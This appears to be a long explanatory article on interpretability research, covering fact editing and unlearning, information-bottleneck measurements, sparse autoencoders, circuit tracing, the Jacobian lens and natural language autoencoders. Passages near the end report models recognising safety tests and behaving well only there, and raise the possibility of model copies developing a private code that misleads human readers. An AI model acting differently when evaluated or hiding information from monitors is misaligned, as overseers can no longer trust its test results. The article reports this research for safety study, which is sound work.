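ROME, one of the editing methods in the comparison with swapped layers, came out of an attempt to locate facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 along with Causal Tracing, the procedure they used to find them. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Causal Tracing adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. On average, restoring early and middle MLP layers recovered the most probability, so Meng and colleagues chose to edit a layer in that range.

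Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best where the tracing effect is strongest, as it should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, then used ROME at the same layers to replace the correct answer with a false one. At layer 6, where ROME is normally applied, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated.

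The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried several editing methods for erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. In these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Information builds up from layer to layer as a model processes a prompt, and a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute, so an edit can succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It shows where information about the answer is present as the model runs, which can differ from where a change would have the most effect.

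Conversely, a successful edit doesn't show that its location was special. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied edits that make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. The model's attention layers contain 1,024 heads, which are small units that work in parallel. Other researchers had used probes to pick out heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and editing 16 of these improved the answers. With a better method of finding the edit, Wang and Veitch got about as much improvement from editing 16 such heads as from retraining the attention output weights in every layer. But editing 16 heads chosen at random often worked just as well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five of those edits were as effective.

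These results concern a model's outputs, which may be too weak a test. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that methods like Causal Tracing are a poor guide to editing. In their experiments, edits in the places those methods chose often did no better than edits to the whole model. They argue that such methods tend to find the parts that turn a fact into an answer and miss the parts that retrieve it. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they used probes to find the MLP layers where information about the sport first appears, then trained only those layers to change the model's answer. These edits held up better when the researchers replaced the original prompt with a multiple-choice question, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back.

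Testing whether a method edits the right weights requires knowing which weights hold the data, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose those weights before training. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only the random 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. They then used three existing methods to remove some people's details, and scored how well each method's changes picked out the weights that held the data, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect.

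For e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, even though the model no longer gave most of the addresses when asked. A simple method that Boglioni and colleagues had told where to look scored 0.915. When they retrained the models on other people's details, more of the deleted addresses came back after the three existing methods than after the informed one. (For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method held up equally well.)

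This fits the suggestion that one part of a model can override another. Changing almost any suitable layer may be enough to change an answer, but removing a fact permanently seems to require changing the weights that hold it. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary training, unlike their experiment, may not confine facts to particular weights, in which case there would be no small set of weights to find.

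Training also affects how much different kinds of knowledge overlap in the weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on English Wikipedia, using a method that steers biology articles towards a small group of weights. They used the method for a different share of each model's training, from none to all of it, and the larger the share, the less knowledge of biology overlapped with the rest. They then made every model forget biology to the same degree. With two of three removal methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of their other knowledge, measured by the rise in loss, as the model with ordinary training. With the third, the difference was small and uncertain. All six models had 254 million parameters and learned from the same text, so neither size nor amount of data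 could be used to predict which model would lose the least other knowledge when biology was removed.

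## Measuring the information in a model's internal activity

Conklin and colleagues, in *Learning is Forgetting*, measure the information in a model's activations rather than in its weights. Readers can easily confuse this measurement with the number of bits a model stores, because research on both describes language models as a form of compression and uses mutual information.

When a model processes a poem that someone wrote this morning, its activations must hold a good deal of information about the poem, or the model couldn't repeat a line when asked. Its weights hold no information about that poem in particular, since training ended before the poem existed. If the model then processes an unrelated recipe, the activations hold information about the recipe instead. A speech that the model memorized during training stays in the weights even when the activations hold nothing related to it.

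### Keeping only what helps

Lossless compression, such as a zip file, lets the recipient recover the original exactly, while lossy compression permanently discards part of it. Conklin gives the example of a phone photo that would take up 25 megabytes with every pixel written out but only 3 megabytes as a JPEG, which leaves out subtle variations in colour that people rarely notice.

The details a compressor can safely discard depend on its purpose. In Bhatia's interview *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (2026), Conklin imagines someone learning to make an omelette from a cook who uses a red bowl. A learner who treats every detail as essential will think that eggs from a blue bowl can't make an omelette, while one who remembers only "eggs in a pan" has kept too little.

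The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000, expresses this trade-off in numbers. It involves an input *X*, an output *Y* that has to be predicted from it, and a representation *Z* calculated from the input. Conklin and colleagues use three quantities:

complexity = *I*(*X*; *Z*), the information the representation keeps about the input

expressivity = *I*(*Y*; *Z*), the information it keeps about the output

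optimality = expressivity / complexity

Suppose the input is one of eight equally likely nouns: cat, cats, dog, dogs, cow, cows, horse or horses. The next word is always "is" after a singular noun and "are" after a plural one.

| What the representation keeps | Complexity | Expressivity | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact noun | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| Singular or plural, and whether the animal has hooves | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |
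| Singular or plural | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Which animal it is | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The best representation keeps only whether the noun is singular or plural. In less tidy cases, more expressivity may cost more complexity, so Tishby and colleagues look for the representation that minimizes

complexity − β × expressivity

where β sets how much a bit of expressivity is worth. The best results for all values of β form a curve called the bound, and no representation can do better. Because a representation can't contain more information about the output than about the input it comes from, its optimality can't exceed 1.

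### From activations to a number

In a language model, *X* is the text up to a given token, *Y* is the text after it, and *Z* is the model's activations at that token. OLMo2 32B has 5,120 of these numbers at each of its 64 layers. Earlier researchers divided the range of each activation into bins, but with 50 bins this takes 50 times as much memory. Conklin and colleagues instead use a method from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), and apply it to each layer as follows:

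1. Scale each token's list of activations to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions, which stay the same for all tokens. The comparison uses the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
3. Convert the 100 cosines into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer directions.
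4. Average the shares over all tokens.
5. Calculate the entropy of the average, and divide it by the largest value possible with 100 directions. The result is 1 if the activations are spread evenly and lower if they cluster.

Step 3 needs an adjustment for the length of the lists. With 5,120 numbers, the cosine with a random direction is typically about 0.014 above or below zero, so converting the cosines directly would give all 100 directions nearly equal shares. Conklin and colleagues therefore first divide the cosines by a small number, roughly 0.005 in this case. A direction with a cosine of 0.014 then gets about 20 times the share of one at right angles.

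To find the complexity, they repeat steps 4 and 5 separately for each group of tokens with the same input:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) = entropy for all tokens − average entropy within the groups

The average gives more weight to common inputs. Grouping the same activations by the text that follows gives the expressivity. Both results are averages over the model's layers.

A made-up example with two directions instead of 100 shows the calculation. Half the tokens are "cat", with average shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and half are "dog", with 0.2 and 0.8. Over all tokens the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1. Within each group the entropy is 0.72, and the complexity is the difference, 0.28. If grouping by the next word gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3 for one word and the reverse for the other, the entropy within each group is 0.88 and the expressivity is 0.12. The optimality is 0.12/0.28, or about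 0.43.

These results lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe how activations differ from token to token. They can't be converted into bits per parameter.

### Expansion, then compression

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through released copies of the 7B OLMo2 model from many points in its training. Early in training, complexity and expressivity both rose. Roughly when the loss began to level off, complexity started to fall while expressivity stayed about the same, so the model moved towards the bound. With complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical, the path looks like a 7.

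The two phases also appeared with 50 random directions and with two other collections of text. When Conklin and colleagues grouped activations by two or more tokens of context instead of one, optimality was higher, but in the second phase expressivity fell along with complexity. They suggest the two fell together because longer passages before and after a given point are statistically alike, which makes it hard to compress one without the other.

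Complexity can fall without the model discarding anything. Suppose the activations for "bank" are at first nearly the same in every context, and later differ between riverbanks and banks that lend money. The activations for "bank" are now more spread out, so the measured information about the word itself can fall even though the model represents its meaning better.

Model size seemed to matter too. OLMo2 32B followed the same path as the 7B model, but the 1B model went back and forth in the second phase and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters have difficulty compressing. But in their results for another family, Pythia, the 1.4B model compressed late in training while the 6.9B model was still expanding, which they attribute to too little training. Ranking the models by training text per parameter gives a more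 sensible order than ranking them by size.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter (approximate) | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compressing |
| OLMo2 7B | 570 | Compressing and approaching the bound |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Going back and forth, away from the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Some compression, but not approaching the bound |

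The table suggests that a small model may compress well if it isn't trained on too much text, though five models trained on different data aren't enough to establish a rule. Conklin and colleagues similarly propose that more complex data may require a larger model.

Another measurement gives a different result for small models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effective rank of last-layer activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. If activations vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% of the variance is in one direction and 1% is in each of the other three, it is about 1.2. After a brief collapse at the start of training, the effective rank rose and then fell in both OLMo2 and Pythia models, including some with fewer than a billion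 parameters.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the directions in which its activations vary little. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, OLMo2 7B's accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 96.6%. So activations can be compressed, in that a few directions contain most of their variance, while most of the information the model needs is in the other directions.

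### Links with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also measured finished models from many developers. The 75 models they plotted lay close to the bound, in roughly the same place. For 47 of them, the researchers compared the measurements with average scores on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. Expressivity alone was unrelated to the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Models with lower complexity did somewhat better (−0.38), and optimality was the best predictor of the three (0.52). The researchers measured all three quantities on ordinary web text, without using any benchmark questions.

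A fourth measurement, which Conklin and colleagues call preference information, had a stronger correlation, 0.76. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. Applying the same method to the two groups of replies measures how much information the activations contain about whether a reply is preferred. Preference information also predicted how well models follow instructions (0.39), but optimality did not (0.07).

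A correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained, and 0.76 leaves about two fifths. Preference information may predict scores partly because the preferred reply is often the more correct one, as Conklin and colleagues point out. A model whose activations separate right answers from wrong ones should do well on tests. The 47 models come from only six families, and models in a family share much of their design and training data. Conklin and colleagues adjusted some of the correlations for size, but better training could improve both the scores and the measurements without either causing the other.

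### Short contexts and a simplified bound

A model can use hundreds of earlier tokens, but most sequences of more than a few tokens are too rare to form groups. Conklin and colleagues therefore limit *X* and *Y* to four tokens each, and mainly use one to three.

Limiting *X* to a few tokens cuts off information the model needs. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the activations at "cabinet" have to reflect that "keys" is plural, which helps to predict "are". But if *X* is only "to the cabinet", that information can count towards expressivity without counting towards complexity. The rule that optimality can't exceed 1 assumes that *X* is the whole input, so it no longer strictly holds. Some of the four-token results do exceed 1, although Conklin and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples of each sequence.

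Rare sequences can also make optimality look too high. If every sequence before and after each token occurred only once in the sample, every group would contain a single token, whether the researchers grouped by *X* or by *Y*. Complexity and expressivity would then be equal, and optimality would be exactly 1, whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for up to three tokens stabilize by about 5,000 samples, so this is mainly a reason to distrust the four-token results.

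Conklin and colleagues simplify the bound by using the line on which expressivity equals complexity. The true bound is often lower. If "is" followed singular nouns and "are" followed plural ones only 90% of the time, a representation that recorded only whether the noun was singular or plural would still have a complexity of 1 bit, but an expressivity of 0.53 bits. Its optimality would be 0.53 even though it kept nothing irrelevant. Conklin and colleagues could calculate a bound numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. Their ratio is useful for comparing models on the same text, but an optimality of 0.8 doesn't mean that a fifth of the information is useless.

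### Whether networks have to compress to generalize

Researchers argued about compression for years before anyone measured it this way in large language models. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks first fit their training data and then compress their inputs. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in a small network that sorted 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They claimed that compression is why deep networks generalize well, according to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021).

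Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and then changed the function each neuron applies to its total input. The original function, tanh, limits activations to between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, most activations end up near one of these limits. Sorting them into 30 bins then puts nearly all of them in the two outermost bins, so a neuron appears to carry only about 1 bit. The more common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so activations have no upper limit. With ReLU, the measured information kept rising, and the network still generalized well.

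The information in the original network had probably never fallen. Identifying one of 4,096 equally likely patterns takes 12 bits. If each pattern produces slightly different activations, anyone who knew those activations exactly could identify the pattern, so the activations carry 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the apparent compression was clustering, in which activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that they fell into the same bins.

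Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron so that the networks they studied could actually lose information. One such network, which classified 97% of new inputs correctly, compressed late in training while its loss on new data was getting worse. A version with a constraint on its weights hardly compressed and reached 98%. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that compressed but generalized poorly. Geiger (2020) reviewed about twenty studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one.

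Networks learn to ignore useless inputs. Saxe and colleagues gave a network 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its total information about the inputs rose, but its information about the irrelevant ones grew at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, so there was no separate compression phase. Later results are mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study that did find compression with ReLU, on a task with irrelevant information. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) cites another study that found compression only when the training procedure discouraged overfitting.

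Conklin and colleagues add evidence that a similar pattern occurs in large transformers during ordinary training, which the experiments on small networks couldn't establish. But the objection about exact information still applies. If different texts always produce different activations, the activations identify the text exactly throughout training, and comparing them with 100 directions blurs the differences much as bins do. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, since transformers add each layer's result to its input, which tends to preserve information. It is therefore safer to interpret Conklin and colleagues' results as changes in how activations cluster. They say they don't estimate the true entropy, only a value that allows comparisons on the same sample of text.

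Conklin and colleagues' results also don't show whether compression causes generalization, because they only observed models that others had trained. Testing this requires changing the amount of compression, as *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* did by alternating GPT-2's training between predicting text and compressing its activations. This halved a measure of the activations' entropy and improved the loss by 4.8%. Encouraging compression can therefore help a language model, but this doesn't prove that compression is why ordinary models generalize. The experiment also used a different measure from Conklin and colleagues'.

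### What an observer can and can't learn

Anyone who can record a model's activations can use Conklin and colleagues' method to compare it with other models, or with earlier versions of itself. Measuring one model took them between 10 and 70 minutes on two to eight specialized processors. Optimality doesn't depend on benchmark questions, so it may also be useful when a model's benchmark scores are unreliable because the answers were in its training data. Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could stop training when a model no longer gets closer to the bound, but they have not yet tested this.

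The method doesn't explain individual outputs, because its results are averages over thousands of texts and all of a model's layers. They don't show which words in a prompt led to an answer, and they may not even change when the answer does. Suppose two models have identical activations and differ only in the final parameters, which turn activations into word probabilities. One writes "the cat is" and the other "the cat are", but both would have the same complexity, expressivity and optimality.

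## What reading a model's internal activity adds

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers have to examine its activations for that prompt and work out what they represent. Most single neurons, the obvious place to start, seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

Anthropic's interpretability team has worked in two stages. It first looks for features, which are building blocks with a recognizable meaning, and then describes how they interact. Sparse autoencoders are used in the first stage and circuit tracing in the second. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a more direct method that converts a layer's activations into a list of words.

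### Splitting activations into features

The usual explanation for neurons that are hard to interpret is superposition. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, there can't be a separate neuron for each concept, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. These patterns interfere little with each other as long as few concepts are active at once.

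A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its input is the list of activations from one place in the model, recorded over a large amount of text. For each token, it does the following:

1. It computes an activation for every feature in a long list, usually much longer than the list of neurons, and replaces negative values with zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons, and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations.

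Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize

loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where λ sets the price of using features. Because of the second term, most features end up at zero for any given token, which is what "sparse" refers to.

A small invented example has two neurons and three features: French text with the direction (1, 0), law with (−0.5, 0.87) and DNA with (−0.5, −0.87). All three features change the first neuron, so its activation would be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the neurons' activations are (2, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild them as 2 × French, or as 3 × French + 1 × law + 1 × DNA, where the extra contributions cancel out. Both are exact, but the feature activations add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours French alone.

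The features come without names, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and propose a label. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment in which researchers split a model's 512 neurons into about 2,000 to 100,000 features. Feature 2663 represented God, and the sentence that activated it most strongly came from the ancient historian Josephus.

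A good label doesn't guarantee a useful tool, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team found after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had hoped for an interpretable version of any activation. They reduced the rebuilding error at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't tell what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, were similarly poor.

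One plausible reason is that an autoencoder learns its features without any information about the task. Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests can search directly for the direction that best detects them, whereas the autoencoder may have split that direction across several features or left part of it in the rebuilding error. Autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, and Nanda and colleagues still recommend them for discovery.

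### Following influence between features

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. Circuit tracing therefore looks for the features that influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in four steps:

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the work of the model's MLP layers with features in place of neurons. It had 30 million features in total.
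2. They ran a prompt through the original model and copied its attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Wherever the transcoder's results differed from the original activations, they added the difference back as an "error node".
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. With attention fixed, a direct contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by a constant. A feature with an activation of 3 and a link of strength 0.5 would add 1.5 to the next one.
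4. They discarded features and links that contributed little, and grouped the remaining features by meaning.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the replacement model's steps from prompt to output. The original model might reach the same answer by different steps, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

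Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues set out to distinguish two ways the model might reach this answer. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, perhaps from a similar sentence in its training data.

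The attribution graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", because it makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin". The other route was a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

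To test whether the original model depended on these steps, the researchers suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a matching set of features for California.

| Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The model answers "Austin" |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
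| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last row is the best evidence. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and nothing in it referred to California, yet the model gave California's capital. Damaging the Texas features might have produced any wrong answer, but the model gave the right capital for the substituted state, so later steps were using those features as the name of the state. If the model had relied only on the shortcut, there would have been no state for the researchers to replace.

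Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The swap also needed a stronger intervention for some places that weren't US states, which suggests that this circuit works better for states than for other places.

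The swap changed the model's activations but not its parameters, so the model stored the same number of bits when it answered "Sacramento" as when it answered "Austin". The storage total therefore can't explain why the answer changed, and measuring it could not have replaced this experiment.

Nor could a total have shown which route a model takes in the first place. Imagine one model that stores a state capital directly for each of 1,050 cities. Picking one capital out of 50 takes about 5.64 bits, so its list takes

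1,050 × 5.64 ≈ 5,930 bits

A second model covers only 1,000 cities but works in two steps, so it stores a state for each city and a capital for each state:

1,000 × 5.64 + 50 × 5.64 ≈ 5,930 bits

The two models have identical totals and give the same answer for any city they both know. Replacing Texas with California would change the second model's answer, but there would be nothing to replace in the first.

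Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach to study how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but doing the same at other positions had no effect. So the model had candidate rhymes available in advance, although it produces text one token at a time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the transcoder missed some features.

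The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also contain error nodes, which can't be interpreted. And because the method takes the attention patterns as given, a graph can't show why the model drew on one earlier word and ignored another.

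### Reading words from a layer

A model's last layer is easier to read than the others because multiplying its activations by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method called the logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers, as if every layer represented information in the same way. This works fairly well in late layers but poorly in early ones. The Jacobian lens is meant to correct this by measuring how an earlier layer's activations affect the last layer's.

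A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Here it records how much each number in the last layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. For one layer and one token, calculate the Jacobian for the last layer's activations at that token and at each later one.
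2. Average these tables over many tokens and a thousand prompts. The result is a single matrix, *J*, for the layer.
3. For a new prompt, multiply the layer's activations, *h*, by *J* and convert the result into word probabilities.

In symbols,

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

where *W* is the fixed matrix that produces the token scores, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point.

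Averaging over prompts separates what a pattern stands for from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose that strengthening a pattern for Texas raises the score of "Texas" by 3 in each of three prompts, and raises the score of "Austin" by 6 in a question about capitals and by 0 in the other two (the figures are invented). The average increase is 3 for "Texas" and 2 for "Austin", so the lens ranks "Texas" higher, even though "Austin" rises more in the question about capitals.

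In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, it listed the next piece of the sentence instead. None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

The researchers also tested whether the words on the list affect the model's output. They prompted it to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction in the activations, the answer changed to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

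In a further test, the researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The lens part contained only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength succeeded in 5%. Some connection between the lens and the model's answers is to be expected, since the researchers built the lens from effects on output, but the size of the gap is more surprising.

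The lens therefore also misses most of what is in the activations. In one comparison, the model read a passage and had to predict a next word that called for the past tense. It chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared on the lens's list. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model had used the information both times, so a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. The lens can only list concepts that fit into a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

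A commenter in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* welcomes the lens as an improvement on the logit lens that takes little compute. The commenter points out, however, that it finds the quantities a model works with but reveals little about how the model computes them. In the arithmetic example, the lists contain 9 and then 7, but they don't show how the model squared 3.

Other researchers have had less success. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two GPT-2 models. The Jacobian lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium one, and neither more data nor further tuning reversed the result. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lens may still work as described on large models. But if its advantage came only from correcting for differences between layers,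 some of that advantage should appear in small models too.

A known weakness of the original lens is that it gives every token position equal weight when averaging, although some positions produce very noisy Jacobians. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

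### How complete an account has to be

Autoencoders and circuit tracing both grew out of an ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team stopped treating this as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. The team now starts with a specific safety problem, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries simple methods first.

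Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognized tests to do this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue that the simple change had been more effective than complicated methods.

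In the comments on Nanda and colleagues' post, one reader objected that choosing research by its expected payoff steers people away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and they accept it might succeed with more time.

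How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on what they want to establish. Subtracting one direction was enough to show that the test result of 0% was misleading. It couldn't show that 8% was the true rate, because the researchers might have missed other ways the model could recognize a test. Ruling these out would require something much closer to the complete account that DeepMind's team has stopped pursuing.

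Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. But newer models can solve more problems without writing the steps down, so developers can learn less from the text. Investigators of recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer networks, have also needed to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

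Translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of autoencoders and attribution graphs are still complex objects that take expertise to read. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so they earn less when the description leaves out something important.

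This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a false sentence helps one copy rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with other methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to such descriptions did better than those without.

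Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its commercial models on tools that turn activations into text. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped start the field, became more optimistic while both teams were lowering their ambitions. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable function and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, researchers can study a network without first training an autoencoder, and so avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce.

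Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that Cammarata had studied with Chris Olah. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. After he made improvements that are now standard, without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. One famous neuron had responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

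He makes a similar claim about language models. He looked separately at the strong positive and strong negative activations of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and estimates that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that come to respond to more things during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

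Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. That qualification is serious because many people would have called "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated without knowing the history, and an ingenious enough researcher can find a connection between almost any two things.

The same news article reported mixed replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University saw the essay as little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so someone could describe every neuron accurately and still know very little about how they work together.

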